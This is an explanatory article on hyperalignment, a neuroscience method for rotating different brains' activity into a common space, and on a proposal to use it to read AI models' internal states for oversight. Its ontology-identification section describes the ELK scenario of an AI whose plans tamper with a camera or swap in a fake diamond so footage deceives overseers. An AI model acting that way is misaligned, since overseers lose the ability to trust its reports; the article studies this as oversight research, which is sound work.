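# Hyperalignment Across Human Brains and the Mapping of AI Concepts onto Human Ones

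## What hyperalignment is and why it might matter for overseeing AI

Hyperalignment is a family of neuroscience methods for comparing activity across brains. The neuroscientist James Haxby and his colleagues introduced it in 2011. When two people look at the same face, their brains carry much the same information about it, but each brain arranges that information differently, so the two patterns of activity can look unrelated in fine detail. Hyperalignment computes a transformation for each person that maps these patterns into a common space, where the same face has nearly the same coordinates for everyone. An artificial neural network also turns each input into a long list of numbers, so a researcher could mathematically treat an AI model as one more brain. This might matter for oversight, which means checking what an AI system is doing and why, and correcting it.

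### The same face in two brains

Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Haxby and Gobbini (2021), in *Shared neural codes for visual and semantic information about familiar faces*, used faces that their participants already knew. They trained classifiers, programs that sort patterns into categories, on some people's brain activity to identify a face from another person's. After hyperalignment, the classifiers succeeded in visual areas for every kind of familiar face, but in areas involved in social cognition they succeeded only for people whom the participants knew personally. Different brains therefore share some information about a particular face, though it is difficult to find.

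Part of that difficulty comes from the measurement. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag nerve activity by some seconds. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes of tissue a few millimetres wide, and records one number for each. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, used data with a resolution of 1.8 millimetres, which is high for the field. But human visual cortex holds about four to six billion neurons, so even a voxel of that size covers a great many of them.

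The traditional way to compare two brains is anatomical alignment. Software warps each scan until its folds and landmarks match those of a standard brain, then treats voxels at the same position in different people as counterparts. This works tolerably well for coarse features. For example, the patch of cortex that responds strongly to faces sits in roughly the same place in most people. But anatomical alignment works badly for the finer patterns within that patch. *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) describes the voxel-by-voxel layout as idiosyncratic, so no warping of the tissue can align these patterns between two people.

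Hyperalignment treats a pattern of brain activity as a point in a high-dimensional space rather than as a map on the surface of the brain. If a region has 500 voxels, its response to one stimulus is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a space of 500 dimensions. This list is called the pattern vector for that stimulus. The full set of distances between a system's pattern vectors is its representational geometry, which shows which stimuli the system represents similarly and which it represents differently.

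Two systems can have the same geometry and quite different coordinates. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a region has only two voxels, and that two people, Ana and Ben, see two faces and a house:

| Stimulus | Ana (voxel 1, voxel 2) | Ben (voxel 1, voxel 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Face A | 10, 5 | 2, 11 |
| Face B | 10, 0 | 6, 8 |
| House | 20, 0 | 12, 16 |

The columns have little in common when compared voxel by voxel. Ana's first voxel gives the same value for both faces, and Ben's does not. Someone who matched each of Ben's patterns to the nearest of Ana's would label all three "face A". But the distances between patterns are the same for both people. The two faces are 5 units apart, face B is 10 from the house, and face A is about 11.2 from the house. Ben's points are Ana's points rotated by about 53 degrees. His first voxel equals 0.6 times her first minus 0.8 times her second,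 and his second equals 0.8 times her first plus 0.6 times her second. If his points are rotated back by the same angle, a classifier built on Ana's data will label them without error.

Hyperalignment does this with hundreds of voxels and many people at once. Finding the best rotation for noisy data is a standard calculation called the Procrustes problem. The name "hyperalignment" comes from "hyperspace", because the method moves the data out of the three dimensions of anatomy. Each axis of the common space is a weighted mixture of nearby voxels, and the weights differ from one brain to the next. Researchers can also reverse the transformation to predict how a pattern in the common space would look in a particular person's cortex.

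Hyperalignment rests on a claim by Haxby and colleagues that different brains preserve the relationships among pattern vectors. They define information as these relationships and treat the behaviour of any single voxel as secondary. Real geometries never agree as neatly as Ana's and Ben's, but Gauthaman and colleagues found that people's responses to natural scenes, once aligned by rotation, match along many dimensions, not only the few that carry most of the variation.

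### AI activations and the meaning of "concept"

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Given an input, each unit takes on a value, called its activation, and the activations of one layer form a vector with one entry per unit. This is the same kind of mathematical object as a list of voxel values. Haxby and colleagues remark that their procedures apply to artificial networks as well as to recordings from neurons or electrodes. Researchers now routinely compare brains with artificial networks. For example, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* converted fMRI responses to thousands of photographs and layer-by-layer activations from vision and language models into tables of distances, then correlated the tables.

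The AI vectors come from a model's activations, all of which a researcher can read exactly, whereas the brain vectors come from fMRI, which gives a blurred and indirect sample of brain activity. But a large model has many layers and components, and the answer may depend on which of them the researcher picks.

A "concept" here is a direction or region in such a space that stands for something. In the example above, the step from the faces towards the house is a crude example. Language models provide better ones. In early models that represented each word as a vector, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen", which suggests that one direction stood for the difference between male and female. More recently, researchers have looked for directions connected with honesty and pushed a model's activations along them to make honest behaviour more likely.

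This definition depends heavily on what "stands for" means. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) takes the pragmatic view that an internal response is a representation insofar as it plays that role in the system's behaviour. A correlation between the response and some set of inputs is weaker evidence and can mislead. The paper cites work on BERT, a language model from 2018, in which certain neurons appeared to encode song titles when the researchers used one collection of texts, and dates of historical events when they used another.

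### The proposal

If brains can share a common space, perhaps people and an AI model can too, and an overseer could then read the model's internal states in human terms. Researchers would show a group of people and a model the same large and varied set of stimuli, record voxel values from the people and activations from the model, and fit a map from each into one space. When the model later processed something new, they would use its map to place its activation vector in that space and see which human patterns were nearby. If the vector landed where people's vectors land when they read about a theft, the overseer would have some reason to think that the model was representing a theft, regardless of its written output.

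Muttenthaler and colleagues survey cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and sort research on the match between systems by its aim. Some studies measure how similar two systems are, some bridge them by bringing their representations into a shared space, and some change one system to make it more like the other. Hyperalignment is the survey's most prominent neuroscience example of bridging. The oversight proposal also counts as bridging, since it leaves the AI model unchanged.

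A related method already maps brain responses into an AI model's coordinates. In 2018, Thomas O'Connell and Marvin Chun used the units of an AI vision model as the common space for several people's fMRI responses to natural scenes, and predicted from the combined responses where people would look in each picture. Their aim was to learn about brains. An overseer would want to map in the opposite direction, from the model to brains, to learn about the model.

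The survey also breaks any such study into five parts that the researcher controls: the data, the two systems, the measurements taken from them, the vectors derived from those measurements (the embeddings), and the function that scores the match. A comparison can go wrong in any of these parts, most easily in the data. In ordinary photographs an object's shape and texture go together, so a model that recognises cats by their fur may look well matched to people who recognise them by their outline. The difference will show only in pictures where shape and texture don't match.

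A model can score well and still differ from the brain in other ways. Models are usually scored against one brain region at a time. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) adds a stricter test that compares a model's whole profile of matches across regions with that of a real brain. The test shows that region-by-region scores are not enough to determine whether a model resembles a brain. A middling score may reflect little more than general-purpose visual features that any competent system would have.

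Another obstacle is that the common space has no labels. Haxby and colleagues note that its axes can be rotated without changing the geometry, so no axis has a particular meaning. Researchers have to supply the human terms themselves, based on what people were looking at or what they said about it. With such a map, an overseer could at best learn that a model's state resembles the state people are in when they see or think about some known thing.

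Nobody appears to have published a working oversight system built on hyperalignment. The proposal is an extrapolation from the method's results with brains and from separate work on comparing AI models.

### Ontology identification

Such a map would address ontology identification, a problem older than the proposal. A system's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to model the world, and ontology identification is the task of finding where an AI's model of the world represents the things people care about.

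The essay *Ontology identification* introduces the problem with a deliberately simple goal, making as much diamond as possible. Diamond has a crisp definition (carbon atoms, each bound to four other carbon atoms), but the goal is still hard to specify for an AI that has learned to predict its camera feed using a program it found itself. Its programmers can interpret the program's output, because they know what a camera feed is, but they have no general rule for finding the number of diamonds in the program's internal workings. Agreeing on a format in advance is not enough either. If the programmers build the AI to think in terms of indivisible atoms, and it then meets evidence of nuclei and quantum fields, the category "carbon atom" no longer refers to anything in its best account of the world. The essay predicts that the problem will arise well before any new physics, as soon as the AI finds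 a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its best-known modern form at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. In *ARC's first technical report*, the center describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report itself, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine, but the AI could hardly have predicted that footage without some internal trace of the tampering.

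Overseers want a translator from the AI's concepts to human ones. In the report's example, a person thinks of the diamond's location as one of a few options, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", while the AI separately records what is at every point in space. The translator has to check each point and match it to the right human option. This is a simple function, but it merges many of the AI's variables into one of ours, which a pure rotation cannot do.

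The natural way to train a translator is on easy cases, where people know the right answer, in the hope that it will also work on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that a program that works out what a human viewer would believe on seeing the footage, and reports that, would pass the same training perfectly. Its answers would differ from a translator's only when the footage deceives people, which is when the answer matters. A map fitted to brain recordings has the same ambiguity, since a person deceived by doctored footage has the brain activity of someone who sees a safe diamond.

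How far apart the two ontologies will be is an open question. Christiano and colleagues think a clean mismatch, such as humans reasoning about solid objects and an AI about vibrating strings, is useful to imagine but unlikely to happen. They worry more about messy differences, in which parts of an AI's thinking match nothing a person would recognise as an abstraction. They were also unsure how much solving ontology identification would help, estimating that it makes up anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty of their larger problem.

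Writers on AI safety have since connected the question to neuroscience. The more similarly brains and AI models categorize the world, the easier it should be to find human categories inside a model. The post *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* argues that to find out whether a model performs a mental operation known from humans, one must first define the operation, and that the best check on the definition is to test it in humans. A commenter on the post sympathizes with this argument but doubts that safe behaviour requires describing a model's cognition in human terms. For example, one can define deception as systematically causing false beliefs, without referring to the brain.

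### Two meanings of "alignment"

In neuroscience, "alignment" means matching representations, while in AI safety it usually means making an AI system's goals and values agree with human ones (value alignment). Because both fields use the same word, people may assume that progress in matching representations is also progress in value alignment.

Muttenthaler and colleagues distinguish matching representations from matching behaviour, because neither guarantees the other. Systems with different representations can behave identically, much as two sorting algorithms produce the same ordered list by different steps. Systems that represent an input alike in their early stages can also diverge later and produce different outputs. Muttenthaler and colleagues still expect the two to be linked in practice, because what a system represents shapes what it learns to do, and they suggest that comparing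 representations could help to locate the causes of bad behaviour.

An AI model could share human concepts without sharing human goals. A burglar and a locksmith may have much the same concept of a lock. Similarly, a model could have every human concept that bears on theft, in the same geometry, and use them to plan a theft. A common space would still be useful to an overseer because it would be meant to make such a plan readable, which matters most when the goals behind the plan are bad.

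## How hyperalignment computes a common space

In the example of Ana and Ben, we knew the angle of rotation. With real brains, researchers have to work it out from how people respond to the same stimuli. For two brains, this takes a few lines of algebra. Extending the calculation to a group, and then to the whole cortex, requires compromises, one of which is that distances are no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

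### One matrix per person

In *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space in Human Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) scanned 21 people while they watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. They focused on ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise faces, objects and places. They recorded its activity every three seconds. For each hemisphere, a person's data form a matrix with 2,205 rows, one per reading, and 500 columns, one per voxel. Each row is a pattern vector, and each column is one voxel's response over the film.

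The rows have to match across people, so row 900 must hold the same moment of the film for everyone. The columns can differ because the rotation accounts for differences in layout.

Before alignment, Haxby and colleagues kept only the voxels whose responses to the film correlated best with other people's, which excluded much of the noisy tissue. They also standardised each voxel's values, which centred every person's cloud of points at zero, so the clouds can be aligned by rotation without shifting them.

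### The Procrustes problem

Call one person's matrix A and another's B. The aim is to rotate B's pattern vectors so that each lands as close as possible to A's vector for the same moment. In matrix terms, this means finding the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

‖BR − A‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of BR and those of A. A matrix is orthogonal if multiplying it by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) gives the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. An orthogonal matrix can rotate and reflect but cannot stretch. The name of the problem is therefore a little unfair, since the Procrustes of Greek myth stretched his guests, or cut off their limbs, to make them fit his bed.

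Peter Schönemann solved the problem in the 1960s. Expanding the square gives

‖BR − A‖² = ‖BR‖² + ‖A‖² − 2 tr(RᵀBᵀA)

where ᵀ marks a transpose and tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Rotation does not change lengths, so ‖BR‖² equals ‖B‖², and the first two terms are constants. The best R is therefore the one that makes tr(RᵀBᵀA) as large as possible.

The matrix BᵀA has a row for each of B's voxels and a column for each of A's. Each entry measures how far the two voxels rise and fall together across the stimuli. Singular value decomposition, a standard routine, splits any such matrix into a product USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S has non-negative numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A trace stays the same when the last factor in a product moves to the front, so

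tr(RᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(ZS), where Z = VᵀRᵀU.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, which makes it orthogonal too, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1. The trace of ZS adds up the singular values after multiplying each by the matching diagonal entry of Z, so it can never exceed the plain sum of the singular values. It reaches that sum when Z is the identity matrix, which happens when

R = UVᵀ.

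Put geometrically, BᵀA amounts to a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. The solution keeps the rotations and drops the stretch.

### A worked example, without and with noise

Suppose that brains A and B have two voxels each and respond to three pictures as follows. The last column repeats B's responses with some measurement error added.

| Stimulus | A | B | B with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
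| Face | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.3, 2.1) |
| House | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.2, 0.2) |
| Shoe | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (0.9, −2.3) |

Without noise, BᵀA = [[−2, −2], [8, 2]], written row by row. The large entry, 8, arises because B's second voxel behaves much like A's first. The singular values are about 8.61 and 1.39, and multiplying U by Vᵀ gives R = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]. This matrix is a quarter-turn that sends any pattern (x, y) to (y, −x). It moves B's face from (0, 2) to (2, 0), the position of A's face, and B's house and shoe also match A's exactly. The squared entries sum to 10 for both A and B, and the singular values also sum to 10, so the formula gives an error of 10 + 10 − 2 × 10 = 0.

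R also works for patterns that weren't used to find it. If B responds to a new picture with (−1, 1), R turns this into (1, 1), a prediction of how A would respond to the picture, which A has never seen.

With the noisy readings, BᵀA becomes [[−1.2, −2.1], [8.8, 2.5]], and the best rotation is about 83 degrees instead of 90. It moves the new pattern (−1, 1) to about (0.87, 1.11), which misses the right answer by 0.17. Yet on the three pictures used for fitting, the 83-degree rotation has a total squared error of 0.13, compared with 0.28 for the true 90-degree rotation. The rotation was fitted partly to the noise in these readings, so it looks more accurate on them than it really is. For this reason, Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby ran all their tests in *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome* (2018) on data they had not used for fitting.

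The risk grows with the number of voxels. A rotation has one adjustable angle in two dimensions and 124,750 in 500 dimensions. The solution keeps U and V but doesn't use the sizes of the singular values, so it matches a direction with a tiny, noisy singular value just as firmly as one with strong evidence. If there are fewer stimuli than voxels, some singular values are exactly zero, and the data don't determine the rotation in those directions.

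### From two brains to a group

With more than two people, it would be possible to rotate everyone onto one chosen person, but then that person's noise would become part of the standard. Generalised Procrustes analysis uses the group average instead. It looks for one orthogonal matrix Rᵢ per person that minimises the sum of ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖² over all the people, where M is the average of their rotated matrices. This is circular, because the average depends on the rotations and the rotations depend on the average. No formula solves for both at once, so the computer has to alternate between them. The version from 2011 runs as follows:

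1. Choose one person arbitrarily as the reference. Rotate a second person's data onto the reference and average the two. Rotate a third person's data onto that average, update the average, and continue until everyone is in.
2. Go back to each person's original data and rotate it onto the average from the first pass. Then take a new average over the whole group.
3. Rotate each person's original data onto the new average. The matrix that does this is the person's final map, and researchers can apply it to any other data from the same voxels.

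The first pass weights people very unequally. In Guntupalli and colleagues' equations, each update takes the midpoint between the old average and the new person's data, so after 21 people the last one accounts for half of the average and the first for less than a millionth. The second pass corrects most of this imbalance. In the 2018 version, it aligns each person to an equally weighted average of everyone else, which also keeps that person's own noise out of the target.

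The common space is still partly arbitrary. Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022), in *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information*, point out that the result depends on the order in which people enter the calculation. A group of m people has m! possible orders, each with its own common space. Generalised Procrustes analysis also has infinitely many solutions, because applying the same rotation to everyone's aligned data does not change the fit, so no single axis of the common space has a meaning of its own.

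Andreella and colleagues also state the procedure's underlying assumption that each brain's data are a rotated copy of one common matrix plus random noise. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every voxel, the Procrustes solution is the statistically most likely rotation. Rotation doesn't reduce the noise, but averaging across 21 people cuts its typical size by a factor of about 4.6 if the noise is independent from person to person.

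The common matrix depends on whose data it is built from. In *Boosting hyperalignment performance with age-specific templates*, Zhang, Gobbini and colleagues (2026) built some common spaces from adults aged 18 to 45 and others from adults aged 65 to 90, then aligned further people to both kinds. About 98% of the younger people and 74% of the older ones matched others better in the space built from their own age group. The differences were small but grew with the gap in age. For studies that compare two groups directly, Zhang and colleagues recommend a single space, such as one built from a balanced sample of both groups, because coordinates from separate spaces would not be comparable.

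The method does not depend on voxels. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) applied generalised Procrustes analysis to artificial neural networks, whose activation vectors can differ in length. The study padded the shorter vectors with zeros to make all the lengths equal, and scaled every network's matrix to the same overall size. It calls the resulting average a barycentre, the central point of a population of networks after differences in position, scale and rotation are removed.

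### Reducing the number of dimensions

At first the common space has as many dimensions as each person has voxels, and many of these dimensions contain mostly noise. Haxby and colleagues therefore joined the group averages for the two hemispheres, which gave 1,000 dimensions, and applied principal component analysis. This technique finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they spread out next most, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions gives a smaller space.

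Haxby and colleagues chose how many dimensions to keep by testing how well they could identify what one person was seeing from other people's data. Accuracy kept improving beyond 20 dimensions, and 35 worked about as well as all 1,000. They found that 35 were necessary only because the film was so varied. When they derived components from still pictures of faces and objects, 12 were enough to tell those pictures apart, and when they did the same with pictures of animals, nine were enough. But neither of these smaller spaces worked well for the other set of pictures or for the film. The figure of 35 therefore depends on the region, the scanner's resolution and the stimuli, and is not a count of the dimensions of human vision.

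Dropping dimensions changes the geometry. In the worked example, the first principal component of A's data accounts for 86% of the spread. If only that component is kept, the distance from face to shoe hardly changes (4.12 either way), but the distance from face to house shrinks from 2.24 to 1.62. The reduced space preserves the large differences between stimuli and compresses some of the small ones. This helps if the small differences were mostly noise, and in their 2020 review Haxby and colleagues cite later work in which spaces with fewer dimensions gave substantially better results. But because the procedure ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, it can also discard a real but small distinction.

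### Carrying a group pattern back into one brain

Because R is orthogonal, its transpose reverses it. If multiplying by R takes a person's pattern into the common space, then multiplying by Rᵀ takes a pattern from the common space back to that person's voxels. In the example, Rᵀ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], which returns (1, 1) to the original pattern, (−1, 1).

Each column of R corresponds to one dimension of the common space and is a pattern of weights over one person's voxels. For B, the columns are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so a group pattern of (3, 2) becomes 3 × (0, 1) + 2 × (−1, 0) = (−2, 3) in B's brain. Another person's R has different columns, so the same group pattern produces a different pattern on their cortex. The 2020 review calls these columns topographic basis functions and models any pattern on the cortex as a weighted sum of them.

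In the 2011 study, Haxby and colleagues used this to locate the face-selective area of a person's cortex without that person's responses to the face pictures. They mapped everyone else's responses to faces and objects through the common space into that person's voxels, then marked the clusters that responded more to faces than to objects. These clusters closely matched the area that a conventional test of that person had identified.

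In *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues (2018) transferred far more data. Eighteen people watched a nature documentary, and an annotation listed the animals, actions, objects and scenery in each shot. For each person, the researchers mapped the other 17 people's responses onto that person's cortex and averaged them. They then trained a model on these averages to predict the response at each point of the cortex from the words in the annotation. On a held-out part of the film, this model generally predicted the person's activity better than a model trained on that person's own, much smaller set of recordings.

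Mapping a pattern into the common space and back can lose part of it. A map onto 35 dimensions has only 35 columns, so its transpose returns only the part of the pattern that lies within those dimensions and loses the rest, called the residual.

### Searchlights: covering the whole cortex

A single rotation of the whole cortex could combine voxels from the back and front of the brain into one dimension just because their activity happened to fit. The rotation matrix R would also be very large, with 40 billion entries for 200,000 voxels.

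The size is the easier problem. A scan with 200 readings gives 200 pattern vectors, which span at most 200 dimensions however many voxels there are. Each person's data can therefore be reduced to 200 dimensions before the rotation without losing any information. According to *Procrustes-based distances for exploring between-matrices similarity* (2023), this reduces the computing time from the order of m³ to the order of mn² for m voxels and n readings, which is a factor of a million here. *Procrustes analysis for high-dimensional data* (2020) presents this shortcut as a way to align brain images of about that size, though the shortcut doesn't prevent the rotation from mixing distant voxels.

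Searchlight hyperalignment deals with distance by working in small neighbourhoods. A searchlight is a disc of cortex around a chosen point, typically with a radius of 20 millimetres. For their film data, Guntupalli and colleagues used 20,484 heavily overlapping discs, with an average of 235 selected voxels in each. They ran the group procedure separately in each disc, which gave every person 20,484 small orthogonal matrices. They then padded each matrix with zeros to the size of the whole cortex and added each person's matrices together.

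The result is one very large matrix per person, in which 98.7% of the entries are zero. Voxels more than about 4 centimetres apart never share a disc, so they never mix. Close neighbours share many discs, and their weights from those discs are added together.

The sum of the rotations is not a rotation. Suppose three voxels in a row are covered by two overlapping discs. The first disc holds voxels 1 and 2, and its rotation is the quarter-turn from the example. The second holds voxels 2 and 3, and its rotation leaves them unchanged. Padding the two matrices with zeros and adding them gives [[0, −1, 0], [1, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]]. The patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are 1.41 apart, but the combined matrix turns them into (0, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which are 2.24 apart. The distance between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) stays at 1.41, so the combined matrix does not simply rescale all distances.

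Local geometry also changes for a second reason, which would apply even if the combined matrix were orthogonal. Researchers usually measure geometry within one patch of cortex at a time. During searchlight hyperalignment, the patch gains some activity from just outside its borders and loses some of its own to neighbouring patches, so its pattern vectors mix a somewhat different set of voxels. This can make two people's geometries more alike, whereas rotating one region in isolation cannot, because the region's contents stay the same. In the studies that the 2020 review covers, searchlight hyperalignment raised the correlation between people's geometries by about half or more.

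Haxby and colleagues interpret the increase as revealing something about the brain. Anatomical alignment, they argue, compares patches that only partly correspond, and exchanging activity across the borders brings together the parts that do. But the combined matrix also filters the data, because it gives small weights to voxels whose activity other people don't share, and this alone would make people look more alike. Guntupalli and colleagues tested this by applying the same filter to anatomically aligned data. On their measure of agreement between people, filtering alone raised the average correlation from 0.15 to 0.22, while the full method raised it to 0.67, so filtering explains a small part of the gain on that measure.

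Andreella and colleagues nevertheless consider the loss of orthogonality a defect, and they object that the researcher has to choose the size of the disc. Their ProMises model keeps a true rotation but biases it toward nearby voxels. Before the singular value decomposition, it adds a second matrix, kF, to the product of the person's data and the group average. Each entry of F is e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between two voxels, and k sets how much distance counts. When k is zero, the result is the ordinary Procrustes solution. As k grows, the rotation depends more on anatomy and less on the data. The extra term also makes the solution unique, but the model assumes that anatomical alignment is already roughly right.

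Researchers have not settled on one approach. *Effects of connectivity hyperalignment (CHA) on estimated brain network properties* used discs with a radius of 10 millimetres to save computing time, because larger discs brought limited gains. *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity* divided the cortex into parcels that don't overlap and aligned each one separately, citing evidence that this is more accurate and more efficient. Each parcel keeps its own geometry, but the alignment cannot move activity across parcel borders, which may be in the wrong place for a particular person.

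### Aligning connections instead of responses

The methods described so far require people to see the same thing at the same time. Connectivity hyperalignment avoids this requirement by changing what the rows of the matrix represent. "Connectivity" here means functional connectivity, the correlation over time between activity in two places in the brain, whether or not nerve fibres join them directly.

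Guntupalli and colleagues spread 1,284 small target areas over the cortex and summarised the activity of each by three time courses, which gave 3,852 targets. Each row of a person's matrix belongs to one target, and each entry is the correlation between that target's time course and the activity of one voxel. A row therefore holds the pattern of a neighbourhood's connections to one distant place, rather than the neighbourhood's response to a moment of a film. The Procrustes steps and the searchlights work exactly as before.

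The rows still have to match across people, so row 40 must refer to the same target in everyone. That match now has to come from anatomy, which aligns targets only roughly, which is why the targets are areas rather than single voxels. If each area were summarised separately for each person, one person's first component could correspond to another's second. Guntupalli and colleagues therefore ran a preliminary hyperalignment within each target area and derived the three components from the group average.

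The method works on recordings of people resting in the scanner. It can also combine data from separate experiments, as *Leveraging shared connectivity to aggregate heterogeneous datasets into a common response space* did with groups of people who had listened to different stories.

Maps derived from connections align responses fairly well, and maps derived from responses align connections fairly well, but each kind of map works best on the kind of data that produced it. Either there are two common spaces, one for responses and one for connections, or both methods give imperfect estimates of a single space. In *Hybrid hyperalignment*, Busch, Slipski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that combining the two kinds of data would help decide between these possibilities. If there were two spaces, a compromise between them should perform worse than each specialised method at that method's own task.

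The hybrid method starts with ordinary response hyperalignment. It then calculates each person's connections from the aligned data, so that the connection targets already correspond better than they would with anatomical alignment alone. Each person now has a response matrix, with a row for each moment of the film, and a connectivity matrix, with a row for each of about 1,175 connection targets. The method multiplies the matrix with fewer rows by a constant so that both have the same overall magnitude, since otherwise the longer one would dominate the rotation. It then stacks the response matrix on top of the connectivity matrix and runs a second round of searchlight hyperalignment on the result to produce the final maps.

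Busch and colleagues tested the hybrid on three groups, each of which had watched a different film. In all three, it made both responses over time and connections more alike across people than either specialised method did. It was no better than response hyperalignment at identifying which five seconds of the film a person was watching, and in one group it was very slightly worse. Overall, these results favour a single space. However, the hybrid uses two rounds of alignment and the specialised methods use one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra round.

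The hybrid still requires everyone to have watched the same film, but the resulting maps can be applied to other experiments. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* derived its maps from about an hour of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and applied them to data from a separate experiment. It is also unclear whether responses and connections should count equally. Busch and colleagues suggest that responses may deserve more weight in visual areas and connections more in prefrontal ones.

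## How well the common space works across people

The Procrustes calculation returns a rotation for any two matrices of matching size, even if the brains behind them have nothing in common, so researchers test the maps on new data. They usually do this with between-subject classification, in which they train a classifier only on other people's brain activity, then use it to identify what a new person is seeing. The new person's map into the common space still has to be computed from their own scans.

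### Identifying what one person sees from other people's data

Haxby and colleagues ran this test on three sets of data in 2011. All 21 participants had watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. Ten of them, at Princeton, also looked at still pictures from seven categories: male faces, female faces, monkey faces, dog faces, houses, chairs and shoes. The other 11, at Dartmouth, looked at pictures of six kinds of animal: ladybirds, luna moths, mallards, warblers, lemurs and squirrel monkeys.

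Haxby and colleagues fitted the maps on one half of the film and tested them on the other. They correlated one person's responses to an 18-second segment (six readings) with the average of everyone else's responses to that segment and to more than 1,000 others of the same length. An answer counted as correct only if the right segment gave the highest correlation. They chose the voxels using only the fitting half, because picking voxels that happened to agree in the test half would have inflated the score. For the still pictures, they fitted the maps on the whole film and used the classifier to predict the category.

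| What the classifier had to identify | Chance | Anatomical alignment | Hyperalignment | Classifier trained on the person's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-second film segment | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |
| Face or object (seven categories) | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Animal (six species) | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

The last column has a gap because nobody saw any part of the film twice, so there was nothing to train a personal classifier on.

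Hyperalignment helped most where the distinctions were finest. With anatomical alignment, classifiers can distinguish faces from houses fairly well, but brain responses to a lemur and a squirrel monkey differ only in their fine pattern. Classifiers trained on other people's hyperaligned data made much the same mistakes as those trained on a person's own data. Neither kind could tell men's faces from women's, and when they misidentified an animal, they usually chose its nearest relative, such as the other insect or the other bird.

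The two kinds of classifier in the last two columns had very different amounts of training data, so their similar accuracy doesn't show that alignment loses nothing. In the face and object experiment, a personal classifier had 49 pattern vectors to learn from, while the between-subject classifier had 441, from nine other people. The extra examples could have made up for whatever the alignment lost. Haxby and colleagues accept that personal classifiers would also improve with more data. The experiment does show that aligned data from nine other people were about as useful as one-ninth as much data from the person being tested, which is remarkable for patterns that look unrelated before alignment.

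In the reduced 35-dimensional space, accuracy was 68.3% for film segments, 64.8% for faces and objects, and 67.6% for animals. Accuracy depended on the number of dimensions in much the same way at both sites, although they used different scanners and settings.

Haxby and colleagues used other people's data to locate a person's face-selective area, as described in the previous section, and did the same for an area that responds strongly to houses. They support both predictions with outlines drawn on the brains of two representative participants, but don't report how much the predicted and actual areas overlap across the group.

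The face area did not appear as an axis of the common space. The first principal component responded positively to human faces and negatively to every animal, and it drew on only small parts of the face area. To recover the whole area, Haxby and colleagues had to use labelled pictures to calculate the direction in the space that best separated faces from objects. Prediction is similarly limited, because the common space can predict how a person would respond to a new picture only if someone else in the group has already seen it.

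### The range of stimuli limits the map

Besides its film results, the 2011 paper reports an equally important experiment that tested whether a film was necessary to build the common space. The result bears directly on any attempt to align people with an AI model.

Haxby and colleagues fitted new maps using the still pictures alone, and these worked well on further data of the same kind. Identification accuracy was 62.9% for faces and objects, about the same as with the film-based maps, and 76.2% for animals, significantly better than the film-based maps' 68.0%. Sampling a narrow domain heavily therefore helps if a researcher cares only about that domain.

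The same maps did badly on the film:

| Participants | Pictures used for the picture-based maps | Film segments identified with picture-based maps | Film segments identified with film-based maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton (10 people) | Faces and objects | 17.6% | 65.8% |
| Dartmouth (11 people) | Animals | 28.3% | 74.9% |

Both low scores are below the 32.0% achieved with anatomical alignment across the whole group. For film scenes, a map fitted on too narrow a set of stimuli seems to have been worse than no functional alignment.

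The algebra suggests that this happens because pictures of seven categories make the pattern vectors vary strongly in only a few directions, so noise determines how the Procrustes solution rotates the rest. When a film scene produces activity in those other directions, the map scrambles it. Anatomical alignment is crude, but it leaves each voxel near its approximate counterpart.

Another possible explanation is that the narrow space had too few dimensions for a film. Haxby and colleagues tested something close to this by keeping the film-based maps but reducing the common space to the few dimensions that best captured faces and objects. Accuracy on film segments fell only to 50.1%. Having few dimensions therefore lowers accuracy, but less than having badly determined maps does.

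The amount of data probably matters less. By the paper's timings, each still-picture experiment lasted roughly 45 minutes, and the film-based maps used half the film, or about 55 minutes. Stronger responses to the film are harder to rule out as an explanation. In matched tests with seven options each, Haxby and colleagues could identify a single reading from the film 74.5% of the time, but one from the face and object experiment only 32.5% of the time. Moving, cluttered scenes evoke more distinctive activity than a face on a plain background, so some of the film's advantage may come from a clearer signal and some from its variety, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

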